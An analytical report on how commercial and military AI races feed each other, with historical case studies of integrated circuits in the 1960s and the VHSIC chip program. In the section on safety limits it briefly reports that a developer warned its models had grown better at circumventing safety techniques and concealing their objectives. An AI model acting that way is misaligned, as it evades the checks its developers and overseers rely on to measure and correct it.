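# How commercial and military AI competition feed each other

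## Two races and the channels between them

Firms and governments are both competing over artificial intelligence (AI). In market racing, firms try to release more capable AI before their rivals do, to win customers, investment and staff. In state rivalry, governments seek military advantage over one another. The two overlap because an army and a bank can use much the same AI, from the same companies and on the same chips. Whether one race speeds up the other affects how either could be slowed. Firms may abandon a limit they have agreed on if a defense ministry wants AI that exceeds it, and a limit that governments agree on may take effect only after firms have passed it.

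Both races center on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American developers. They train a model on vast amounts of text, images and computer code, using many thousands of specialized chips, and then adjust its behavior with further training. Compute is the processing power used to train and run these models.

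### What each side is trying to win

Firms want paying customers, mostly businesses. Anthropic gets around 80% of its revenue from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, and competes with OpenAI for corporate clients, distribution through the big cloud companies and investors' attention. Anthropic published its prospectus for a share sale in October 2026. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) highlights nearly 2,000 customers who each pay the company $1 million a year or more.

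The prospectus also helps explain the hurry. Anthropic has committed to spend $637 billion on compute, under multiyear contracts that set minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its customers pay by usage and have made no multiyear commitment. To cover the bill, the company has to keep its models good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper ones improve. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

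The US military wants AI that helps it decide and act before an enemy does, and the enemy its planners chiefly have in mind is China. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out its aims in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth asked for AI that helps commanders manage a battle, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, and for a process that turns intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. The armed services have similar aims. The Department of the Air Force promises "decision advantage over near-peer adversaries" in the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, and the U.S. Navy means to "out-learn and out-fight any adversary". An armed force at peace has no sales figures to show whether it is ahead, as a firm does, so Hegseth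 ordered other measures, including how fast the department deploys new AI and how much its staff use it.

### Why the same inputs serve both

Economists call technologies like AI and electricity general-purpose technologies. *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI* (Bayer, 2023) gives the usual criteria: such a technology keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and yields its full benefit only once related technologies adjust to it. A model that summarizes contracts for a law firm can summarize intercepted messages for an intelligence officer, on the same chips. American law calls such goods dual use, which it defines as "capable of meeting requirements for military and non-military application" (as quoted by the Potomac Institute).

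Commercial and military AI share some inputs more than others. Both use nearly identical chips and models, and the department intends to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars private investors are putting into AI. Engineers can work for either side, though Hegseth had to order special hiring and pay rules to attract them to the department. Data overlaps least, because the department holds records from two decades of military and intelligence operations that companies cannot collect themselves. Hegseth believes no other military can replicate those records.

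Technology moves between military and commercial use in both directions. Spin-off is technology that the military developed or bought first and that later enters commercial use. An everyday example is satellite positioning in car navigation systems, which the encyclopedia entry *Dual Use Technology* traces to the military's GPS network. Spin-on is technology that firms developed for commercial markets and the military later adopts. A Pentagon clerk who drafts a letter with a commercial model on GenAI.mil, the department's AI service for its three million civilian and military personnel, is using a spin-on. Both terms describe where a technology started and where it went, not whether the transfer made anyone move faster.

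### Five channels

The commercial and military AI races can speed each other up through purchases, research funding, the transfer of finished technology, the movement of people and data, and political argument. Each of these channels can work in either direction.

A purchase speeds up development when it lets the seller do what it could not otherwise afford. In the 1960s American missile and spacecraft programs bought integrated circuits that were still too expensive for most civilian products. Early orders like these move a maker along the learning curve, in which unit cost falls as cumulative production grows, and later buyers pay less. Those buyers can include armed forces, and the Potomac Institute lists commercial economies of scale among their reasons for buying civilian goods. An order may also matter more as a signal to investors than as income. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024),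 in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied small research awards from the US Air Force and argue that a startup with such an award can show venture capitalists that a large customer is interested. One of their examples is Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software, which received its first federal contract through such an award in 2019 and had obtained at least $756 million in contracts from the armed services by the end of 2023. AI firms seem willing to take military orders. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they regard the Department of Defense as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

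Research funding comes before procurement, and its balance has shifted a long way from the military toward commercial firms. According to Gallo's *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, US defense research made up 36% of the world's research and development spending in 1960. The Defense Department no longer dominates, though Howell and colleagues point out that it is still the largest single investor in research anywhere. In AI, commercial firms pay for most of the work. A VoxEU article on defense research gives both sides of a dispute over how defense research spending affects private research spending. Supporters credit Israel's defense spending with many successful startups. Critics answer that secrecy keeps the findings from civilian firms, and that military projects may displace private research, in which case total innovation could even fall.

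At least one study does not support the complaint about secrecy. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* compared patents from organizations that serve the defense sector and found no difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread. Patents are public, however, so this method misses anything the military kept secret. In AI, finished technology now moves mostly from the market to the military, and it moves quickly. Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which ties the military's schedule to commercial releases. He made the ability to meet that schedule a primary criterion for choosing vendors.

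People who work on military projects carry away know-how that isn't listed in any contract. One of the department's projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technologists to try out new ways of fighting, and the technologists take what they learn back with them. Data can move as well. Hegseth authorized the department's chief digital and AI office to release any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and gave officials who refuse the office's requests seven days to justify the refusal. If contractors are among those users, they could use records that no commercial customer could supply to improve their military products. Whether their civilian products improve too depends on what the contract lets them keep.

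Political argument links the two races even when no technology changes hands. When someone cites a foreign military threat to win permits, subsidies or lighter rules, the commercial race speeds up because companies face lower costs or shorter delays. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, warned in 2021 that the United States risked falling behind its peer competitors without a national effort, and Bowne builds on that warning to argue for drawing in commercial firms. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a military research center, reads the 2026 strategy as an intentional convergence of defense modernization and economic competitiveness. Land is also on offer, and GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* highlights the plan to use private capital for new data centers on the department's own grounds. The argument also works in reverse. Hegseth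 called the military transformation a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", which makes commercial progress a reason for military haste. The threat may be real in all of these cases, but the argument would have the same effect if it were not.

### How to tell which race pushed the other

Commercial and military AI competition can speed up at the same time without either causing the other to accelerate, since a better chip helps both. To show that one accelerated the other, it helps to know who paid for the additional work, who set the specification, which use came first, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

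Paying at the margin means supplying the money that decides whether the next factory, chip design or training run goes ahead. A buyer's share of total sales can be a misleading measure of this. An army that buys a tenth of a factory's output might still be the reason the factory exists, because it ordered when nobody else would. If commercial orders had already paid for the factory, the army could buy half the output and change very little.

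A technology's specification shows whether the military or the market steered its development. The military did if officers wrote down what they wanted and engineers built it, and the market did if a firm built for its own customers and the military took the existing product. The Air Force awards that Howell and colleagues studied come close to an experiment on this point. The program had long held competitions on narrow topics, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the researchers compared firms just above the cutoff for an award with firms just below it, because the two groups should differ in little except the award.

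The main sample was 2,283 firms that had never won an award from the program. Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points. It raised the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points, compared with a sample average of about 7%. A conventional award did neither, though it made the firm more likely to win further awards from the same program. Military money therefore advanced both the military and the commercial side when the firm wrote the specification. It is doubtful how far this applies to frontier models, because the firms and the awards were small. Comparing winners with losers also measures effects on firms rather than on the pace of a whole field, and it cannot reveal whether the winners gained partly at the losers' expense.

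Dates of first use are easier to establish but prove less. If the military used a technology first, its need may have sped up development, or it may have been only the first user of something already being developed. Early military adoption can even delay wider use. According to *Dual Use Technology*, Chinese armies adopted the wheelbarrow in about 100 BC, and the emperor kept the design secret for many years.

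What would have happened otherwise is the hardest of the four to settle, because nobody can observe it directly. A broken relationship sometimes provides the next best evidence. In February 2026, after a dispute over military use, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts the dispute. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic still spent close to $10 billion on compute in the following quarter. Each side could evidently manage without the other. But the department still had other commercial suppliers, so the episode is poor evidence of how a military would manage without any commercial AI.

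Findings from one period or country may not hold in another. Mowery (2010) concluded in *Military R&D and Innovation* that the channels through which military activity affects innovation have changed significantly as armed forces and industries changed. Most of the research concerns the United States after 1945, and Mowery found very little comparing the United States even with its NATO allies.

### Where a safety limit can apply

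A safety limit is a rule on how developers train, test or secure a model, how the model behaves, or what customers may use it for. Hegseth's strategy affects all of these.

| Stage | Example of a limit | The Department of War's position, January 2026 | Do civilian and military versions share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | No models with ideological "tuning" | Largely |
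| Testing and security | Delaying release until tests for dangerous abilities are complete; guarding the model against theft | Latest models within 30 days of release; fewer obstacles in testing and certification | Before release, yes; afterward, only in part |
| Model behavior | Refusing to help with a cyberattack | Moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" | In part |
| Permitted use | A contract that rules out fully autonomous weapons | "Any lawful use" language in every AI contract | No |

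Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer does it once and sells the result many times. The civilian and military versions therefore normally share the same training, and the 30-day rule leaves little time to build anything different. The tests that the developer runs before public release also cover both versions. Once deployed, however, the military copy may run on classified networks, under the department's own security approvals, where the developer can see less of what happens.

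The commercial and military copies of a model share much of their behavior because they share training, but a developer can retrain one copy to refuse less or change its standing instructions. Alignment, the match between what a model does and what its developers and users intend, is harder to alter for a single customer. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. A fault of that kind would be present in both the commercial and military copies.

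Each customer's contract sets how that customer may use a model. The all-lawful-purposes clause that Hegseth ordered lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the vendor's own policy says. A firm can grant that clause to one customer and keep its restrictions for everyone else without changing the model. Pressure on earlier stages, such as testing, is much harder to confine to one customer. If a firm cuts its tests short to meet a military buyer's deadline or to release before a commercial rival, every user gets the less-tested model.

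## Integrated circuits for missiles and spacecraft, 1958 to 1970

An integrated circuit is a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries several connected transistors and other components. The chips used to train AI models are modern integrated circuits. The first large buyers of integrated circuits were a moon program and a nuclear missile program, and the technology has become a standard example of military spending that launched a commercial industry. The figures are unusually good for a case this old because economists have worked out how much of each year's output the government bought.

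### Private inventions with a military customer in mind

By the 1950s military electronics had become too complex for the available parts to work reliably. A B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s report by Air Force Systems Command. Workers had to join these parts one by one, and any joint could fail. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, cites a 1952 study that found that vacuum tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors were sturdier than tubes, but workers still had to join them to other parts.

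Each armed service paid for a different remedy. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on modules of miniature parts. The Navy tried thin films of circuit material on an inert base. The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", in which a solid block would do the work of a whole circuit without parts that corresponded to conventional components.

Working without government money, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a circuit made entirely of semiconductor components in August 1958, and two weeks later one with all its components on a single bar of germanium. Fine gold wires, attached by hand, still joined the parts. In July 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent for a circuit that replaced the wires with metal lines deposited on the chip's surface, so that a factory could make it in quantity. Noyce built on the planar process, a way of making transistors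 in large batches that his Fairchild colleague Jean Hoerni had developed, also with private money. According to *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999), the planar process made obsolete most of the transistor production lines that the military had helped to pay for.

The inventors of the integrated circuit did not need a grant to know that the military might buy it. Kilby knew the armed services were interested, and Slomovic concludes that his company, Texas Instruments, apparently had only military customers in mind. Once the circuit existed, the Air Force gave the company $1.15 million to design and make silicon versions, though it also continued its own molecular electronics program.

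Military interest could also threaten the spread of a technology to other firms. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 for telephone equipment. It worried that the military would classify the device, so it told the military only one week before the public announcement, which it could do because it had paid for the research itself. AT&T then licensed the transistor widely and invited other firms to visit and learn how to make it. Engineers who left Bell Laboratories also spread the knowledge, including William Shockley, whose former employees founded Fairchild's semiconductor business. Much of this would have been illegal if the military had classified the transistor in 1948.

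### Who bought the first circuits

IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker in 1960, and it decided against integrated circuits for System/360, its new family of computers. IBM had good reason to wait. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes the first circuits as fairly slow, able to replace only a handful of components, and many times as expensive as the separate transistors they replaced. Saving a few ounces mattered far more to the designers of a spacecraft or missile than to a company with a computer in an air-conditioned room.

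NASA's Apollo program needed a guidance computer small enough to fly to the Moon, and the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed it. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) describes how Eldon Hall, the engineer in charge, bought the circuits. Hall had first tried to use Kilby's circuits in a computer for the Navy's Polaris missile. The Navy paid $1,000 each for 64 of them, but they came too late to use. In early 1962 the laboratory ordered 100 circuits from Fairchild at $43.50 each, and they arrived within days. A computer built with them would run 2.5 times as fast as the existing design and take up less room. NASA agreed to the change, although rival computer makers objected that nobody had proved the circuits reliable.

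The first version of the Apollo computer took nearly 200,000 circuits, at an average of $20 to $30 each. Laws puts the project's share of American production in 1963 at 60%. That share is probably of circuits rather than dollars, because the entire order came to $4 million to $6 million at those prices, while 60% of that year's $16 million in sales would be almost $10 million.

The Air Force's Minuteman II nuclear missile program was the other big buyer. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design custom circuits for the missile's guidance system. One of the museum's pages lists 22 of these circuits, but another, *ICs Rocket to Success*, lists 13. By 1965 the program had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of integrated circuits. Apollo's main circuit was a standard part from Fairchild's catalog that any computer maker could order, whereas the missile's contractor had circuits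 made to its own requirements.

Slomovic reproduces total sales figures that the economist John Tilton compiled in 1971. The last column shows sales to all other buyers, calculated by subtracting the government's purchases from the total.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | To the federal government ($ million) | Government share | To everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
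| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Tilton estimated the government's share for the first three years. "Government" here includes the armed forces, NASA (a civilian agency), and the agencies responsible for atomic energy, intelligence and aviation. Apollo was part of the contest with the Soviet Union but was not a weapon, so using these figures to measure military demand overstates it.

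The government's annual purchases of integrated circuits grew at nearly the same pace in both periods, by $53 million between 1962 and 1965 and by $58 million over the next three years. Other buyers' purchases grew by $22 million in the first period and $175 million in the second. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* dates the first commercial computer with integrated circuits to 1964, when Scientific Data Systems, a young company, shipped its SDS 92. Burroughs, a much larger firm, soon planned to buy 20 million circuits for a single series of computers. Chipmakers ran short of capacity, and the main ones lost interest in Apollo's exacting orders. The government's share of the market kept falling in the 1970s.

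### What volume did to the price

Early orders mattered so much because of the learning curve. The usual formula is

C(N) = C(1) × N⁻ᵇ

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(N) is the cost of the Nth, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. Slomovic gives an example from the memory chips of the 1970s, whose price per bit dropped to 68% of its earlier level with each doubling. That makes b about 0.56.

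Part of the saving comes from yield, the proportion of circuits that work. In typical figures that Slomovic cites, about 9% of the circuits of a new design survive every stage of manufacture and testing, compared with 26% for a mature design. If a batch costs the same to process, each working circuit costs about a third as much. Fairchild had to make an improvement of this kind to meet Apollo's demand. In 1963 the company could not keep up with orders because a long, very hot step in its process was damaging the silicon. A technician named Ed Porter suggested growing layers of silicon on the wafer, a method engineers had recently developed for transistors, and yields rose more than 25-fold.

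The formula also means that a small buyer can have a large effect if it buys early. A firm that has made 1,000 circuits doubles its experience with one more order for 1,000, while a firm that has made a million needs an order for another million to get the same percentage saving.

Silicon transistors, which Fairchild and others made by the same planar process, are a real example of the curve. Langlois and Steinmueller list American sales from 1957 on. Firms sold 26.6 million in 1962 at an average of $4.39, and 50.6 million in 1963 at $2.65. The 1963 sales raised the total since 1957 from 56.3 million to 106.9 million, slightly less than a doubling, and the price fell to 60% of its 1962 level. With these numbers, the formula gives a b of 0.79, so a full doubling would have cut the price to 58%.

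The effect of each doubling was different in other periods. From 1957 to 1960 it lowered the price only to about 89% of its previous level, and from 1960 to 1965 to about 59%. Langlois and Steinmueller attribute the steep decline to the planar process. Some of the price decline that seems to come from higher volume was therefore the result of an invention, and crediting all of it to government orders would overstate the government's contribution.

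The formula also describes costs, whereas the sales figures record prices. A firm may charge far more than its costs while it has no competitors, or less than its costs to win orders that will bring them down later. The average price also depends on who is buying. In the late 1950s, according to Langlois and Steinmueller, transistors for the military sold for four times as much as those for civilian customers. Suppose the military pays $4 and everyone else pays $1. If the military's share of purchases falls from half to a tenth, the average price falls from $2.50 to $1.30, even if no factory has become more efficient.

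Even so, the price of integrated circuits fell too far for a change of customers to be the whole explanation. By November 1965, a Fairchild chip with two logic gates, the switches that computers are built from, cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). Less than four years earlier, Hall had paid $43.50 for each Fairchild circuit. The parts were not identical, but Burroughs's plan to buy 20 million would hardly have been possible at the old price.

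### How orders spread know-how

Government customers added to volume and also paid premium prices, which gave firms a reason to invest before there was any other market. Slomovic reports that in the middle and late 1950s the military paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did, a smaller gap than the fourfold gap for transistors alone. Cohen, Leheny and colleagues, who studied the Defense Department's later difficulties in buying chips, write that producers used this premium to keep their lead and advance the technology.

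The government also made progress payments, in installments as the work went on. A small firm could meet its wages and buy equipment before delivery, and it lost less if a design failed. For a company with a new process and no other customers, these payments may have mattered as much as the price.

Military and space customers also helped chipmakers by testing what they bought and reporting what had gone wrong. NASA required the MIT laboratory to inspect its suppliers' factories and manufacturing methods as well as the circuits. Hall built nearly all of the computer's logic from one type of gate, which took more chips but gave engineers many identical parts to test, so they could be more confident about how often one would fail. Other customers could rely on that evidence too, and Laws believes that Apollo's commitment gave the circuits credibility in the wider market.

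Second sourcing, in which a buyer arranges for at least two firms to be able to make the same part, probably did the most to intensify competition. Buyers do this to protect themselves against a strike, a fire or a bad batch, but it requires the original maker to let a rival learn how to make its product. Slomovic found that firms nonetheless considered the practice beneficial. A new firm with a clever design could reassure customers by having an established company make it as well, and a firm with no design of its own could earn money by copying another firm's while it prepared one.

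Apollo shows how hard the transfer could be. Hall placed orders with five more companies to qualify them as suppliers, but only one, Transitron, delivered on time. In 1964 Philco, an early transistor maker that Ford had bought, negotiated a license from Fairchild, set up a dedicated production line in Pennsylvania and quoted a lower price than its rivals. It made most of the 800,000 circuits for the second version of the computer, which flew on every crewed mission, and Fairchild collected royalties. In 1966 Texas Instruments and Fairchild settled their patent dispute and began licensing the integrated circuit to anyone who would pay, so know-how also spread through commercial agreements.

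Newer firms also got a larger share of government purchases than of government research funding. In 1959 AT&T's manufacturing arm and eight vacuum tube makers received 78% of federal research money for semiconductors, though they had only 37% of sales. Newer firms made 69% of military sales. Officials who awarded research contracts favored companies they knew, but those who needed working parts bought from any company that could supply them.

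### Did the military create the industry?

In the foreword to a report by Air Force Systems Command, its head, General Bernard Schriever, attributed the "birth and explosive growth" of integrated circuits to wise policy at the Defense Department, dynamic management by the command and a spirited response from industry. Schriever was hardly a neutral judge, since he was praising his own organization. The report presents the integrated circuit as the first practical product of molecular electronics, but Slomovic observes that it did not fit into any of the services' programs, and Kilby had made one without their money. Schriever argued more convincingly that the technology grew out of an operational problem, the unreliability of Air Force equipment, and that without this problem there would have been less reason to take the risk.

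A 1977 MIT study, which Slomovic quotes, found that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" had resulted directly from defense-sponsored projects. Defense research had produced far fewer patents than commercial research, and a far smaller proportion of its patents had found commercial use. The history of the silicon transistor fits this finding, since the government spent $5 million on research into silicon transistors, but the successful one came from private work at Texas Instruments.

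The MIT finding is strong evidence against the claim that the military invented the technology. It has much less bearing on whether the military got the industry started, because in 1962 the industry already had inventors but lacked buyers. Two companies had working circuits to sell. The government bought them, and according to Tilton's figures, no private customer did. Langlois and Steinmueller reach a similar judgment about semiconductors generally, concluding that federal demand did more to advance the industry than federal research and production grants did.

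A more cautious objection is that demand only brought the industry forward by a few years. As Slomovic explains the argument, the telephone system would have needed transistors anyway, and computers would eventually have grown so complex that their makers had to adopt some kind of integrated circuit. Slomovic does not fully accept this, because new uses and new capabilities kept prompting each other, and it is hard to say how either would have developed alone. Even if the objection is right and demand did not create the industry, it still sped up the industry's development by a few years, which may be the entire advantage in a race.

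By Tilton's figures, the industry shipped $140 million worth of integrated circuits from 1962 to 1965, $111 million of it to the government. Without those orders, chipmakers would have had at most $29 million in sales to learn from, and probably much less, since most private purchases came after prices had dropped. Because the government paid a premium, its share of the circuits was smaller than its share of the spending.

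Europe and Japan offer a rough comparison, since their firms had no military market of this size. Both concentrated on germanium transistors, which were cheaper and good enough for radios. Japan succeeded with them, exporting more semiconductors than it imported from 1956 until 1968, but its transistor imports grew by 45% a year from 1961 as silicon took over. Langlois and Steinmueller think that American firms without military revenue would probably have developed at a similar pace and in a similar direction to European and Japanese firms. But Europe also lacked a large computer industry, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of military demand from the effect of demand from computer makers. The British firm Ferranti developed one of Europe's first families of integrated circuits for the Royal Navy in 1961.

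IBM's choices may be the best clue to the length of the delay. It shipped its first computer with integrated circuits in 1969, years after government orders had helped to make them cheap. If other computer makers had waited for IBM, the commercial market would have opened about five years later. Scientific Data Systems might not have waited, but in 1964 it was buying circuits from factories that government orders had kept busy for two years.

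## Military chip and AI programs after the market outgrew them, 1979 to 1994

Apollo and Minuteman II had helped to make integrated circuits cheap enough for other customers, who by the 1970s were buying far more of them than the government was. The Defense Department had been the chipmakers' best customer, but many of them came to prefer doing without its business. From 1979, the department funded research programs to regain the influence it had lost as a buyer.

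### An awkward customer

Slomovic reproduces sales figures for all semiconductors, including the separate transistors that integrated circuits gradually replaced. The table covers selected years, and its last column is the total minus the government's purchases.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | To the federal government ($ million) | Government share | To everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
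| 1955 | 40 | 15 | 38% | 25 |
| 1960 | 542 | 258 | 48% | 284 |
| 1965 | 884 | 247 | 28% | 637 |
| 1968 | 1,159 | 294 | 25% | 865 |
| 1970 | 1,337 | 275 | 21% | 1,062 |
| 1972 | 1,912 | 228 | 12% | 1,684 |
| 1973 | 3,458 | 201 | 6% | 3,257 |
| 1975 | 3,001 | 239 | 8% | 2,762 |
| 1977 | 4,583 | 536 | 12% | 4,047 |

The surveys behind these figures changed in 1969, so part of the fall around that year may come from a different way of counting, but the trend is clear. Between 1960 and 1973, the government's purchases fell by about a fifth, before adjusting for inflation, while other buyers' purchases grew more than elevenfold. Makers of computers, calculators, watches and cars accounted for much of that growth.

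Chipmakers were reluctant to supply the military because it was a small customer that asked for a lot. Its chips had to survive radiation and a wider range of temperatures, and pass a testing program that no commercial buyer required. A maker had to keep supplying the same chip for as long as the weapon stayed in service, long after commercial customers had moved on, and the size of the orders was hard to predict. Slomovic also writes that relations had soured. Officials now demanded formal guarantees and audits, and they had grown wary of new companies and untried technology because a failure would exceed the budget and attract press coverage.

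In the 1970s, defense contractors who could not get advanced chips built their own factories. That did not solve the problem, because Pentagon managers hesitated to pay for new chip designs early in a weapon's development, and later there was no time to design them. According to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), by 1980 many weapons carried chips at least ten years behind those sold commercially, and the gap was widening.

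### Very High Speed Integrated Circuits

The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program. Its planners wanted weapons designers to get chips as good as the best commercial ones, and to get them just as early. They told bidders that they preferred military electronics companies over chip companies, because military electronics companies were more likely to put the results into weapons. They also encouraged the two to team up.

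| Phase | Start | Contractors | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1980 | Nine companies or teams | Nine-month studies of how to reach the goals |
| 1 | May 1981 | Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW, Westinghouse | Chips with 1.25-micron features, running at 25 megahertz |
| 2 | Late 1984 | Honeywell, IBM, TRW (with Motorola) | Chips with 0.5-micron features, running at 100 megahertz |
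| 3 | 1980, alongside the others | About 50 organizations | Materials, design software, manufacturing tools |

A micron is a thousandth of a millimeter, and the feature size is the width of the smallest details on the chip. The program's planners combined speed and density into one measure, the functional throughput rate:

functional throughput rate = logic gates per square centimeter × clock cycles per second

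Phase 1 required 5 × 10¹¹ gate-hertz per square centimeter, which is 20,000 gates per square centimeter running at 25 million cycles a second. Phase 2 required 10¹³, or 20 times as much. Even with a clock four times as fast, chips would need five times as many gates in the same area. Making features 2.5 times narrower could in principle achieve that, because each gate would take up less than a sixth of the area.

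These goals were demanding, but the program office acknowledged that the leading chipmakers were already working toward them. The office expected to make the technology available some years earlier and to get it into weapons sooner.

The program's cost grew several times over. Slomovic gives an initial figure of about $200 million. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, began reviewing the program in 1983, and GAO (1985) found that the estimated cost had risen from $339 million to $781 million. Most of that increase came from two planned subsidies, $192 million to help contractors make more usable chips at lower cost and $148 million to pay weapons developers to try them. By 1990 the Pentagon had spent about $918 million on the program.

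GAO doubted that the subsidies were needed. The Pentagon expected the cost of a chip to fall from about $5,000 to $1,500 by 1987 without the manufacturing subsidy, and to $500 with it. At a saving of $1,000 a chip, the $192 million would pay for itself only if weapons makers bought 192,000 chips. Demand was already falling short of the Pentagon's assumptions. Meanwhile, more than a dozen other companies were investing their own money in similar chips. GAO advised the Secretary of Defense not to approve a further $62.2 million for weapons developers. The Pentagon disagreed, and GAO later recorded the recommendation as not implemented.

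By December 1984 the contractors had produced only about half of the 29 planned types of Phase 1 chip, but they eventually completed the set. Phase 2 went less well. TRW's "superchip" had more than four million transistors, over half of them spares that could replace faulty ones. When TRW demonstrated it in December 1989, it ran at 12 megahertz, against a goal of 100.

Getting the chips into weapons proved harder than making them. A Pentagon advisory task force chaired by William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research, had warned in the Defense Science Board's *Optimal Planning and Execution of DOD VLSI Activities* (1982) that the greatest risk was a "sluggish or incomplete implementation" of technology that worked. In 1988 Slomovic could find only one weapon being supplied with the chips, the F-111D jet. Contractors blamed weapons managers for refusing to risk new technology, but the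 managers also had a reason to refuse, since the new chips still cost more than older ones.

By 1990 the VHSIC Program Office could cite a Navy airborne computer due to enter production that year and the F-16's radar processor, due the next. The new version of the Navy computer needed five chips, down from 13, and its designers reached a working prototype in 30 months instead of 42. Honeywell's Leonard Weisberg, who had been the program's first architect at the Pentagon, counted more than 40 military projects that had adopted the technology or were designing it into future products.

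### Secrets the contractors wanted to sell

The companies had joined mostly because they expected to use what they learned in commercial products. They put in their best engineers and a great deal of their own money, though the amount is uncertain. In 1988 Slomovic put the total for all the contractors at about $300 million, but two years later Weisberg claimed that Honeywell alone had spent about that much. On either figure, military sales were a poor return.

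The Pentagon had reasons to stop them. Intelligence reports described a steady loss of American technology to the Soviet Union, and Soviet engineers could take apart any chip sold openly. When Congress approved the first funds, it required the Pentagon to control exports of the technology under the rules for weapons. This was a sharp change, because the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules had until then covered general-purpose chips, even those built to military specifications.

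Officials then argued for years over how far to go. The Pentagon's policy staff wanted to classify the whole program. Its research staff objected that this would raise costs and keep the technology from American companies and allies. The Secretary of Defense sided with the policy staff, but pressure from industry leaders helped persuade them to consider alternatives. A 1986 instruction left the information unclassified but required protection much like that for classified material, though few contracts ever included its terms.

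Slomovic noticed that the Pentagon wanted defense contractors to share VHSIC technology with each other but keep it out of commercial products, while each contractor wanted to sell it commercially and keep it from rivals. IBM kept the technology from rivals by mixing it with proprietary methods that the Pentagon could not force it to share.

Intel refused to take part from the beginning. Both Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, another large chipmaker, cited possible security restrictions as a reason. Staying out did not visibly harm Intel. By late 1988 it was preparing to launch the 80486, a commercial processor with over a million transistors and 1-micron features, finer than those of the Phase 1 military chips. General Electric, which had dropped out after Phase 0, funded its own similar program and was only about a year behind the official one.

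The part of VHSIC that spread most widely was VHDL, a computer language in which engineers describe what a chip should do and then simulate it before manufacture. Designing a chip in 1980 cost between $100 and $200 per gate, so a chip of 20,000 gates could cost more than $2 million to design. The program paid for VHDL, and the Pentagon freed information about it from weapons-export controls in January 1984, when work on the language had barely begun. By the end of 1988 it was an international engineering standard, and chip designers still use it. This clear spin-off suggests that secrecy rules limited VHSIC's other potential spin-offs as much as the military's unusual requirements did.

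### What kind of lead did the money buy?

VHSIC's defenders argued that the United States faced a larger Soviet force and had to make up for numbers with quality. Perry's task force expected better chips to make the most important weapons more than ten times as cost-effective. Weisberg estimated in 1990 that the program had brought advanced military chips forward by three to five years. Larry Sumney, the program's first director, said that before VHSIC experts had not expected half-micron chips until the turn of the century, and that they were now close to commercial use. Neither man was impartial, but Slomovic, an independent judge, also thought the program had probably given the United States several years' lead in weapons.

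If Weisberg was right, each year gained cost the Pentagon between $184 million and $306 million. That may have been a good price for an advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, but it is hard to say what the advantage was. The United States already led the Soviet Union in chips, mostly because of commercial firms. The Defense Science Board called this a commanding lead in innovative technology and thought the free exchange of research was one of its causes. The military lacked a quick way to turn that lead into weapons. VHSIC should therefore be judged on how fast its chips reached the armed forces, which is where it did worst. The F-16 radar processor was due to enter production in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up. A helicopter sonar processor that the program's supporters singled out for praise was not due in service until 1995.

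Sumney answered that the Pentagon took ten years to develop any weapon, and that changing this was not part of VHSIC's assignment. Soviet planners may also have reacted to American weapons long before those weapons were ready, in which case the program could have mattered without any chips in service. Sumney and Weisberg offered no evidence of such a reaction.

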